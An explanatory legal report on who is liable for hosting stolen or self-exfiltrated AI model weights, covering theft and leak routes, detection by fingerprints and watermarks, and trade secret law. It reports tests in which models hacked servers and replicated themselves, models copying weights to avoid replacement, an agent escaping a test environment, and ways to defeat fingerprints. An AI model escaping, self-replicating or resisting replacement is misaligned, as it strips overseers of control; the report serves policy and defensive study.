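# Legal liability for hosting or assisting stolen and self-exfiltrated AI model weights

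## Who hosts stolen or escaped models, and what liability means

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of computer files and software that reads them. The files contain the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, therefore mostly keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet.

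Weights can still end up elsewhere if a hacker or an employee steals them or a business partner leaks them, and a model might one day copy its own weights to an outside machine. The copy has to sit on somebody's hardware, often not the thief's. Liability is legal responsibility, which can mean having to pay for harm, obey a court's order or face punishment. Whether hosts are liable matters because they are usually easier to find than thieves, and because turning off a host's machine stops the copy that runs on it. In an August 2026 notice on its AI law website, the University of Copenhagen points out that escaped AI agents might survive on various hosts across the internet, which raises the question of who is liable for the harm they do.

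In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the American policy research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Copying them costs almost nothing. The copy is identical and the original stays in place, so the developer may not notice that the weights have been copied. Whoever holds the copy has the model without having paid for the data, algorithms and computing power behind it, as the developer did.

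The copy is also outside the developer's control. Closing a customer's account or withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous doesn't affect files on another company's disk. If investigators find and delete one copy, any others keep working. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a leak or theft could seriously weaken the US government's ability to respond to a dangerous system, and they want protections in place before developers build one. A stolen model still works after newer models surpass it.

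### What it takes to run a copy

The weights of even a very large model fit on a consumer hard drive, but running the model is harder. The computer uses billions of weights for every fragment of a word it produces, so to run at a useful speed it has to keep them in the fast memory of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors.

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the size of each weight, usually one or two bytes. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran several openly published Qwen models. One, with 27 billion weights, ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes each, its weights take up 54 gigabytes. Another, with 122 billion weights, ran on two H100s, newer chips that also have 80 gigabytes each. At one byte each, its weights take up 122 of the 160 gigabytes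 available.

Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish how large those models are. A model with a trillion weights, a size some open models have reached, would need 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Holding it would take at least thirteen H100s, before counting the memory used by users' conversations. These chips usually come eight to a server, which draws up to about ten kilowatts, more than five times what an ordinary American household circuit supplies. Compressing the weights to half a byte each reduces the memory needed, with some loss of quality, and lets the 27-billion-weight model fit on a good gaming card.

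So a thief needs hardware as well as the files. A national intelligence agency may own a suitable data centre and need no outside host. Most other thieves would have to rent computing power, which requires an account with a cloud company and a way to pay. An escaped model would own no chips, so it would have to rent a server, find a person willing to supply one, or break into one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists obtaining money or computing power among the abilities a model would need to replicate in the wild, alongside extracting its weights and installing itself on new machines.

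### Four routes out

Outside hackers have already stolen model weights, though apparently not a frontier model's. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for other businesses, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group stole billing information and access credentials, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the second, intruders got into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, moved from there to the machines and ran an unauthorised job. The stolen data included unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Because the intruders came in through a supplier of the customers' supplier, better security at the customers' own offices would not have helped.

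The Fireworks attackers seem to have been after access tokens instead, according to 杨. Criminals resell these tokens through underground gateways while the victim pays for the computing. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, and it has cost some companies more than $100,000 in a day. The same gateways could presumably sell access to a stolen model. In an earlier theft in October 2022, intruders got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, and strangers were soon sharing the weights of its image models over file-sharing networks.

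VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* puts the number of attack methods in the RAND report at about 40, and some of them start with people who already have access. The best-known insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 and a jury convicted in January 2026. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software, but not model weights, into a personal Google Cloud account, which made Google the unwitting host of its own stolen secrets. An engineer with access to weights could try the same thing, although such large files are harder to move unnoticed.

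Licensed recipients have leaked complete, working language models onto the open internet. In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a compressed model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a website where people share model files. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. In both cases the recipients had the files lawfully and then passed them on, or let someone else do so, without permission.

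Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights out without a human directing it to leave, is known only from tests, and even those tests do not fully meet the definition. Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research instructed models to break into a server and set up a working copy of themselves there. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. In a longer demonstration, it started on a rented machine in Canada and installed itself on machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the opening prompt. Closed models cannot access their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's to copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse.

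The researchers asked for this behaviour, and each target had one easy flaw and no further defences. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* likened the test environments to "soft jelly". That is a fair reason not to treat the success rates as forecasts for well-defended companies, but many real servers are badly defended too. There is less evidence that a model would try this without instructions. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an external server after learning that they would be replaced. Min (2026) reports for Euronews that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough once working copies existed elsewhere, so acting against one host might achieve little if a model did get out.

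There appears to be no confirmed case of a frontier model copying its own weights out of its developer's control. OpenAI models did escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the account in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* mentions no copied weights. *But have the weights left the server*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called on OpenAI to show that no copy had left. Several commenters thought a copy unlikely, because a model normally runs its code on a different machine from the one that holds its weights, and developers restrict how much data can leave the machine with the weights. One commenter admitted that the separation was a guess, and people outside OpenAI don't seem to have grounds for more confidence than that.

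Another commenter suggested that an AI agent's harness, the program that steers it, could leave without the weights and use stolen credentials to keep calling the model on the developer's own servers. This would complicate any legal claim, because a company that stored only the harness would not have any stolen weights.

### Seven example hosts

The law treats hosts very differently depending on what they do and what they know. Seven invented ones cover most of the range.

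- The unaware cloud rents out chips by the hour. One of its accounts is running a stolen model, but the bills get paid and the company never examines what its customers run.
- The notified cloud is in the same business and has the same kind of customer. The difference is a letter from the developer, which identifies the account and says that it is running stolen weights.
- The model repository is a public website for sharing model files. A stranger uploaded the weights under an invented name, and anyone can now download them.
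- The reseller bought a powerful model from a broker at a suspiciously low price and asked few questions. It runs the model on its own servers and sells access by subscription.
- The home user downloaded a leaked, compressed copy and runs it on a gaming computer. No money changes hands and nobody else uses it.
- The willing helper gives an escaped model a server on purpose. Perhaps the helper believes the model deserves its freedom, or perhaps the model offered payment.
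- The hijacked firm owns some AI chips for its ordinary business. An escaped model broke into its machines and runs there without anyone's permission, and at first without anyone's knowledge.

Two types of host, the willing helper and the hijacked firm, arise only when a model escapes. The other five types could hold a copy however it got out. Real events will also mix the types. If the four-country chain had been a real attack on rented machines, each target would have had two hosts, a hijacked firm that rented the machine and an unaware cloud that owned it. In October 2026, Fireworks was in nearly the same position as a hijacked firm, except that its intruders were human.

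### The legal terms

In a civil case, one party sues another for money or a court order. Here, that is typically the developer suing a host. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison. One act can lead to both, so the reseller might face a lawsuit from the developer and an indictment. A developer in the United States cannot start a federal prosecution and can only report what it knows. Prosecutors with limited time may give a home user low priority.

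The burden of proof, the duty to convince the court, normally falls on the side that brings the case. In an American civil case, the claimant generally has to show that its version is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. English civil courts apply much the same standard, called the balance of probabilities. German civil courts require more, since the judge must actually be convinced of a disputed fact. American and English prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For hosts, the difference between the civil and criminal standards matters most when the dispute is about what they knew, though knowledge is more important under some laws than others. Emails showing that a reseller probably guessed that a model was stolen or had escaped could be enough for a civil judgment but not for a conviction.

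Damages are money that a court orders the loser to pay, usually to make up for the claimant's loss. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop, such as shutting down a server, and disobeying it risks punishment for contempt of court. For model weights, an injunction is often more useful than damages, because no home user could pay for the loss of a frontier model and money cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied. An injunction can also come sooner, since a court can grant a preliminary one before trial. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a claimant in US federal court must generally show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm before trial that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

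A host is directly liable when its own conduct breaks a rule, for example when the reseller exploits a secret it has no right to use. Secondary liability covers a host that helped someone else commit a wrong or, in some areas of law, profited from it. Claims against a cloud company will often be secondary, because the customer chose and ran the files while the company supplied the chips. But secondary liability normally requires a separate wrongdoer, such as a hacker or a disloyal employee. A model that copied itself out is not a legal person, so a developer that sues the willing helper may have to show that the helper's own conduct was unlawful.

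## What a host knows and how it could find out

Whether a host is liable often depends on what it knew, and only the developer's letter separates the notified cloud from the unaware one.

### Degrees of knowledge

Lawyers use several terms for the states of mind between innocence and intent. The table puts them in rough order of blame.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | The host has no sign of the truth, and reasonable care would not have revealed it | The unaware cloud, whose customer pays on time and draws no complaints |
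| Negligence | The host doesn't know, but a reasonably careful host would have found out | A hijacked firm that never reads its own security alerts |
| Reason to know | The host has facts from which a reasonable person would infer the truth, whether or not it did so | A reseller whose broker offers a frontier model for almost nothing |
| Recklessness | The host is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead | A reseller that thinks the model might be stolen and buys it anyway |
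| Wilful blindness | The host believes the fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it | A reseller that expects bad news and tells its staff not to ask the broker any questions |
| Actual knowledge | The host knows | A notified cloud that has checked the letter and found it correct |
| Purpose | The host wants the wrongful result | A willing helper that sets up a server so that the model can escape |

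Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a person has reason to know something if the information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it. So a cloud company that never scans its customers' disks doesn't have reason to know what is on them just because a scan would have shown it. Negligence, by contrast, can cover a failure to look, but only where the law imposes a duty of care.

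The US Supreme Court set out its test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version, but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer missed the patent. The dispute was about what Pentalpha knew before April 1998, when it learned that SEB had sued one of Pentalpha's customers.

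The Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", as too weak because it requires neither a belief in a high probability nor any active effort. Pentalpha still lost, largely because it had withheld information from its own lawyer. A cloud company that simply never looks at what it hosts would not meet this test, but the reseller in the table probably would.

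Every large cloud company knows that some of its customers break the law, but it may not know which ones. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a trademark case, eBay knew that a lot of counterfeit Tiffany jewellery was for sale on its site. A federal appeals court held that eBay was not liable without some knowledge of which particular listings were fake, but warned that a company can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the details. By the same reasoning, a repository's operator doesn't know that a particular file is stolen just from reading about model theft in the news.

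In some areas of law, even specific knowledge isn't enough to make a provider liable. The internet provider Cox received more than 163,000 notices of copyright infringement in two years, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). But the Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar verdict against it in March 2026, because a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service for that use. Crouch (2026) points out in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that the copyright statute, unlike patent law, has no framework of its own for contributory infringement. The decision concerns copyright, so it doesn't settle how much a host has to know under other laws.

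### What each host can see

A cloud company mostly sees its customers' account details and resource use. A thief can fake any of the account details, including the name, contact information, payment method and login addresses. The company also measures chips, hours, storage and traffic for billing. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the traces that AI systems leave for investigators, lists contracts, payments and usage logs among the records of rented training hardware. Renting chips to run a stolen model would leave much the same records. These records help an investigator who already suspects an account, but they don't make an account look suspicious. A customer who uploads a terabyte, keeps sixteen H100s busy and steadily sends out small amounts of text looks like any business running a large open model.

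To learn more, the company would have to open the customer's storage, which contracts and privacy law often restrict. It would find file names, which anyone can change, and usually a small configuration file listing the model's number of layers and other dimensions. Unfamiliar dimensions might hint at an unreleased model. The model repository can find out much more easily, because people upload files there for others to read and it can examine every one. It can also see the uploader's account, the number of downloads and the comments.

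Smaller hosts often know more than cloud providers do. The reseller has the files, the price and the broker's messages. Asking the model who made it proves little, since models sometimes name the wrong company after training on text that other models wrote. The home user probably found the file through a post that described it as leaked, and the willing helper may have learned from the model how it got out. The hijacked firm would notice heavy chip use, unfamiliar programs and unexplained traffic. Those are good signs of a break-in, but the firm could detect the intruder without knowing that it is running a stolen model.

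Encryption hides much of what a cloud company could otherwise see. If a customer encrypts the files with a key the company doesn't have, the company can't read them on its disks or as they cross its network. But chips can't run a large model on encrypted weights at any practical speed, so the customer has to decrypt them in the machine's memory. Whoever controls the machine could in principle read them there.

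Confidential computing closes that gap by protecting an area of memory with keys that never leave the processor, so even the cloud company's administrators can't read it. Before sending the decryption key, the customer can use a signed report from the chip to check that nobody has tampered with the software it is running. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre AI chips since the H100. The cloud company still sees the account, the payments, the chip hours and the amount of traffic, but not the model.

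Hospitals and banks have good reasons to buy confidential computing, so a customer's choice of it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A company that sells it to everyone wouldn't seem to be wilfully blind, because it has no belief about any particular customer. Moving one customer onto it after a warning about that customer would look much more like wilful blindness.

### Recognising the weights

The simplest check is to compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the developer supplies the stolen file's hash, a repository can search for it among its stored files almost instantly. A match is near proof of an identical copy, because two different files practically never have the same hash. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so compressing the model or fine-tuning it (training it a little further) defeats the check. Thieves may well compress a large model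 anyway, to run it on fewer chips.

Statistical fingerprints instead measure resemblance between models. Training starts from random numbers, and further training usually leaves traces of them in the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on these traces. A model's layers contain thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. Any agreement between unrelated models is due to chance, so the test can give an exact p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this closely.

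Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on an extra 750 billion tokens (fragments of words), more than a third as many as in its original training. The test also traced Miqu-70B, the model that leaked from Mistral in January 2024, to Meta's Llama 2. A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that withstands shuffling, but it doesn't give exact p-values.

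*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a method that can detect shuffling and still estimate a p-value. It compares one pair of weight tables at a time and never runs the model, so a modest computer is enough. On a public benchmark, at a 1% false alarm rate, it identified every derived model, while four earlier methods identified between 37% and 99%. Adding random noise to part of the weights ruined the models before it hid the match. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes might still escape detection.

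A more recent method runs the suspect model on 200 secret inputs and measures how much each layer changes the signal passing through it. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that it made no errors on 98 pairs of related models and 672 pairs of unrelated ones. Three rival methods wrongly flagged between 71% and 100% of the same unrelated pairs as related. Those methods compare how models represent text internally, and models that learn from similar text come to represent it similarly.

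Even with zero errors in 672 pairs, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 672, or about 1 in 224, by a common statistical rule of thumb. The pairs also came from only seven model families, so they are not 672 independent pieces of evidence.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, examined more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier weight fingerprints were unreliable at distinguishing unrelated models from different-sized models in the same series. Their method separated the two groups better. That distinction could matter to a host that has a suspected copy of a developer's large private model and only the developer's small public model to compare it with. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fingerprints designed for text models are much worse at identifying models that also handle other media such as images, as most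 frontier models do.

All these methods need access to the suspect model's internals. A developer that suspects the reseller may only be able to buy a subscription and ask the model questions, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes establishing a model's ancestry that way as still challenging. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works without internal access, using prompts optimised to draw out consistent word preferences. In tests on five base models and about 700 variants, false positives stayed near zero.

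*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that models predict recent training examples better than old ones. If a suspect model predicts the later examples from the developer's training run better than the earlier ones, it probably descends from the developer's model. On more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases.

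A developer can also mark the weights in advance. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) hid a 128-bit message in one layer by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. The message records the time and the origin of the copy, such as the data centre. Adding it took a tenth of a second. After light fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the hidden bits had changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The paper did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. Unlike a fingerprint, a mark that survives can identify the individual copy as well as the model.

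### What a match tells the host

If a repository scans a million stored models for one stolen model, using a test with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it will get about 100 false alarms. If five real copies are among the million and the test catches them all, the repository has about 105 matches, and each has about a 5% chance of being real. A reasonable person wouldn't infer theft from that, so a match alone probably doesn't give the repository reason to know. Ignoring it probably isn't wilful blindness either, since 5% is not a high probability.

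But the repository could easily check further by running a second test on the matches. If that test had the same false alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 0.01 false alarms would remain on average. Under the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, a person can be liable for holding a trade secret if the known facts would have led a reasonable person to inquire further and learn of the wrong. Under that standard, a repository that discards all 105 matches without examining them risks liability.

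When a developer points to one account, the host runs the test once instead of a million times. If the developer's letter had already made theft seem 50% likely, a match would raise the probability that the files are a copy to about 99.99%.

Even then, the match shows only that two models are related. Miqu matched Llama 2 because Mistral had built it on Llama 2, which Meta offers under a public licence. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) used a fingerprint to suggest that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE might derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei denied it, and Zhang and Goldstein list the model's origin as unclear. Since Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights, a true match wouldn't have shown that anyone stole them. A cloud company that finds a frontier model in an account can't tell from the weights whether the customer has a licence.

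### What a notice has to contain

Usually only the developer can say who has permission to hold the weights. In a useful notice to the host, the developer therefore explains why the customer lacks permission, for example because it has never licensed the model to anyone. The notice should also include the account, file or server address and the time the developer observed it. The host needs evidence it can check, such as a hash or a fingerprint test, and the name of someone who can answer questions. No American statute prescribes a form for trade secret notices, although copyright law does for requests to remove infringing files.

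In the EU, a notice under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act should include a reasoned explanation of why the material is illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. Such a notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Stolen weights may be a hard case because they look exactly like licensed copies.

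A letter claiming only that somebody on the host's servers is running a stolen model creates general awareness, like eBay's. If the letter names the account but offers no evidence, the host knows only of an accusation, which could be mistaken or come from a malicious competitor. If the letter includes evidence the host can test, the host will find it hard to deny having reason to know. A host that believes the letter and refuses to run the test risks a finding of wilful blindness. If the customer uses confidential computing, the host can't run the test on its own, but it can ask the customer for an explanation, and a refusal would be one more fact to draw an inference from.

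Developers have reasons to hold this evidence back. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but a thief who learns that hosts are searching for it can change it by altering one number in the file. The fingerprint that Tang and colleagues use is under a third of a megabyte, but the host would also need the secret inputs, and a thief who obtained them could try to retrain the model so that it no longer matches. To compare weights directly, the host would need some of the developer's own. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues works even if its method is public, but it requires the training examples and their order, which developers guard closely and which may be evidence in copyright lawsuits against them. Revealing where a watermark is makes it easier to remove.

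A developer that sends the letter also admits a security failure to another company, which might forward it to the suspected thief. A neutral laboratory could hold the developer's data and run the test for both sides, but the host would have to hand over a customer's files before it knew whether the accusation was true.

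## Trade secret claims against someone who receives the weights

An American developer that finds its weights on someone else's machine will probably sue for misappropriation of a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) created a federal civil claim for this, and nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA), a model law. The two are so similar that owners often sue under both, and federal judges borrow reasoning from state cases.

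### What the developer has to prove

Section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2021), defines the main terms. The developer must show that it owns the weights or holds a licence to them, that they are a trade secret, and that the host misappropriated them. The secret must also relate to a product or service used or intended for use in interstate or foreign commerce, so an unreleased model can qualify.

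A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

A host that acquires a trade secret misappropriates it if the host knows or has reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means. A host that discloses or uses a secret without consent misappropriates it if the host itself obtained the secret by improper means. Disclosure or use without consent is also misappropriation if the host knows or has reason to know at the time that the secret came through someone who obtained it by improper means or who owed the developer a duty of confidence, such as an employee or a licensee.

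Another rule covers secrets that reach a host by accident or mistake, such as when a developer sends a file to the wrong address. Disclosing or using such a secret is misappropriation only if the host had reason to know of the mistake before it materially changed its position, for example by building a product around the file.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. They don't include reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made) or independently developing the same thing. A hacker, a disloyal employee and a licensee who leaks the weights all clearly use improper means, but a model that copies itself out may not, because the Act seems to be written for human wrongdoers.

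### Whether weights are a trade secret

The DTSA covers all types of technical and scientific information, however stored, and its examples include formulas, programs and codes. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) lists model weights among the secrets that AI developers can hold. Tishler's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026) says that frontier weights "comfortably satisfy" the two conditions. Copyright in weights is doubtful because no person writes them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The rise of trade secret litigation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the DTSA does not require a human creator.

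No court seems to have ruled on stolen frontier weights. A host would probably fail if it argued that the weights have no value, since a rival would have to spend a great deal to train an equivalent model. Selling access to a model does not reveal its weights, because customers only receive its answers. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the secret, but if another company then trains the published model further in private, the new weights can be that company's secret.

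The host has a better chance if it argues that the developer didn't take reasonable measures to protect the weights. The fact that the weights got out doesn't prove this by itself. The Act lists theft and electronic espionage as improper means, and it could never help a victim of theft if every successful theft proved that the owner had been careless.

Courts have not demanded perfect security. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built DuPont plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret chemical process. A federal appeals court let DuPont sue and said the law did not require the company to put a roof over the unfinished plant. By the same reasoning, a developer that encrypted its weights, restricted staff access and capped outgoing traffic could lose them to a foreign intelligence agency and still have a trade secret.

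An escape would be harder to excuse if the developer had let the model read its own weights and use the internet freely. Models have already tried to escape in tests, so a developer can't easily say it had no warning. A court would look at what the developer knew before the escape and what further protection would have cost. The escape would be evidence of a gap in security, but reasonable precautions can still leave gaps.

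Sharing weights with licensees doesn't necessarily end their secrecy. In 1971 a Delaware court protected design drawings that a computer maker had given to many customers, because contracts and notices on the drawings required confidentiality. Meta's position after the LLaMA leak would have been weaker if it had approved every applicant without checks or attached no conditions.

### Receiving the weights and passing them on

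A host does not necessarily acquire a secret by receiving it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over a recruiting presentation in which one of xAI's former engineers allegedly revealed training techniques for its Grok 4 model. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for a second time in June 2026. She reasoned that asking a new hire to discuss past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

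Lin also held that passively receiving a secret isn't enough, according to *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a page from Beck Reed Riden, the law firm where Tishler is a partner. In an earlier decision, a California federal court had said that a person acquires a secret by actively seeking ownership or control of it. The firm contrasts xAI's case with one that Apple brought against OpenAI in July 2026. Apple alleges that a former employee used a flaw in its login system to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI, which would be active acquisition if true.

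A cloud company that only rents out chips looks much more like a passive recipient, because it doesn't seek its customers' files or choose what they upload. A later letter can't change what the company knew when it received the weights. The developer could argue that refusing to give up the weights after the letter amounts to taking control of them, but xAI's case makes that argument difficult, at least in northern California.

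Disclosure is a larger risk for a repository, which sends a complete copy of the weights to everyone who downloads them. A cloud company whose customer sells only the model's answers isn't disclosing the weights to anyone. Liability under the DTSA depends on knowledge at the time of each disclosure, so a repository that was innocent at first could misappropriate the secret by serving another copy after it receives a well-supported letter asserting the trade secret claim. The repository could reply that the uploader made the disclosure and its servers only carried it out. Section 230, a federal statute protecting internet services, may give it a further defence.

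### Whether a cloud company uses them

The cloud company's chips perform calculations with the weights every time the model produces an answer, so in a physical sense the company uses them. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition also defines use broadly, as any exploitation of a secret that is likely to injure its owner or enrich the defendant, and the cloud company is paid for the hours the stolen model runs.

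On the other hand, the host would earn the same rent for its chips if the customer ran a weather simulation, so arguably only the customer exploits the secret. This seems the better view of ordinary chip rental, and it would usually leave the developer with only a secondary claim against the host.

The answer could depend on the company's business model. Some companies run models for their customers and charge by the token, while others offer models in a catalogue under their own brand. A company that put the stolen model in its catalogue would be using it in its own product. A company that took a share of the customer's sales would fall between these two kinds of business.

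### Running a model after *Silvaco v. Intel*

A host that runs stolen weights for its own purposes might still deny using the secret, citing *Silvaco v. Intel*, a 2010 California appeals court decision. Silvaco sold SmartSpice, an electronic circuit simulator. A former employee took its secrets to a competitor, Circuit Semantics, and built them into a rival program, DynaSpice. Silvaco won a judgment against Circuit Semantics in 2003, then sued customers who had used DynaSpice, including Intel.

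Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, which computers can run. As *Trade secrets and software* explains, the translation loses the programmers' comments and labels, so it's hard to reconstruct the source code from the object code. Silvaco's secret was its source code, and Intel had received only object code.

The court held that Intel had neither acquired nor used the secret. Using a secret meant exploiting it directly, for example by putting it into one's own product. Running something that another company had made with the secret did not count. The judges compared Intel to a diner who eats a pie baked from a stolen recipe. The diner doesn't use the recipe, even if he knows the baker has been accused of stealing it. *Calif. High Court Snuffs Out Intel Trade Secrets Suit* (Meyer, 2010) reports that California's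 highest court effectively ended the dispute that August.

A host that runs weights could argue that, like Intel, it uses a product without using the trade secrets behind it. Nobody can learn from reading the weights how the developer chose its data or trained the model. The host never receives the training code, and it gets answers from the model much as Intel got simulations from DynaSpice. The statute also refers to "knowledge of the trade secret", and a person who runs a model doesn't know its weights in any ordinary sense. The judges in *Silvaco* worried that a rule against running such software would force customers to shut it down as soon as anyone claimed that its source code was stolen. A business that depended on a model would face the same threat.

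This argument seems weaker than it first appears, because the developer can claim the weights themselves as its secret. Intel never had Silvaco's source code, but the host has all the developer's weights and can copy them, publish them or train them further. Lee's *Ideas Are Protectable As Trade Secrets* quotes the *Silvaco* court's description of a trade secret as information that its possessor can choose to reveal or withhold, and the host can do either with the weights. Software companies also routinely sell object code to customers, whereas developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves.

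According to *Downstream Liability in Trade Secret Litigation After Silvaco* (Cacovean, 2011), *Silvaco* leaves open the case where a product contains the secret itself. Cacovean thinks the owner could seek an injunction to stop the secret from spreading, but that a customer who doesn't know about the secret shouldn't be liable. A customer who first learns of the secret from a letter might argue that it bought in good faith and has already spent money building on the product. The DTSA gives that customer limited help, because it protects someone who has changed position only in its rule about accidents and mistakes. If the secret came from a thief, a customer who keeps using it after having reason to know of the theft commits misappropriation.

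Courts outside California may not follow *Silvaco*. Sunstein's *Overzealous trade secret plaintiff gets his just desserts* describes a Massachusetts ruling that running object code might be misappropriation, and a Utah ruling against a customer who knew the seller had obtained the source code improperly. The California judges criticised both rulings.

*Silvaco* gives much better protection to someone who only asks the model questions. The reseller's subscribers receive text, and ordinary conversations don't give them the weights or a practical way to reconstruct them. A subscriber who suspects that the model is stolen is still in roughly the same position as the diner who has heard about the recipe.

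It would be different if a subscriber collected millions of answers to train a competing model, a technique called distillation. The subscriber could normally call this reverse engineering, but under the official comments to the UTSA, a person must first obtain the product by fair and honest means. Buying access to a model known to be stolen may not qualify. Tishler points to *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper means even though anyone could look up a quote by hand.

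Beck Reed Riden's *The black box problem in AI trade secret litigation* explains that proving stolen material contributed to another company's model can be very difficult without access to the model's training records. This difficulty does not arise when a host runs an unchanged copy, because a fingerprint test can identify the weights.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 can reach a person who sells goods that significantly benefit from a stolen secret, or stores them for sale, if that person knew or ought to have known about the theft. A seller might therefore be liable, but not a customer who only uses the goods. It's unclear whether a model sold as an online service counts as goods. In England the usual claim is for breach of confidence. The UK Supreme Court held in *Vestergaard v. Bestnet* (2013) that a co-founder of a rival mosquito net business wasn't liable for its use of a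 stolen secret that she had neither received nor known about.

### When publication ends the secret

Weights stop being a trade secret once they are generally known to the people who could profit from them. The best-known decision on internet leaks is the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). The association licensed a system that scrambled films on DVDs to prevent copying. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which could unscramble them, appeared online. The association said the program's author had broken a licence agreement by reverse engineering a licensed DVD player. Andrew Bunner posted a copy of DeCSS on his website so that people could play DVDs on Linux computers.

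In November the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding removal, and about 25 sites complied. The association sued on 27 December. By then at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries had carried the program or linked to it. Supporters handed out copies at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

The trial judge ordered Bunner and the other defendants to stop distributing the program. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that free speech did not bar such an order if trade secret law justified it, and sent the case back to the lower appeals court. That court found that trade secret law did not justify the order. Nobody had shown that the information was still secret when Bunner posted it, and if it wasn't, he could not have disclosed a trade secret. The order also could not have protected the secret by the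 time the association sued.

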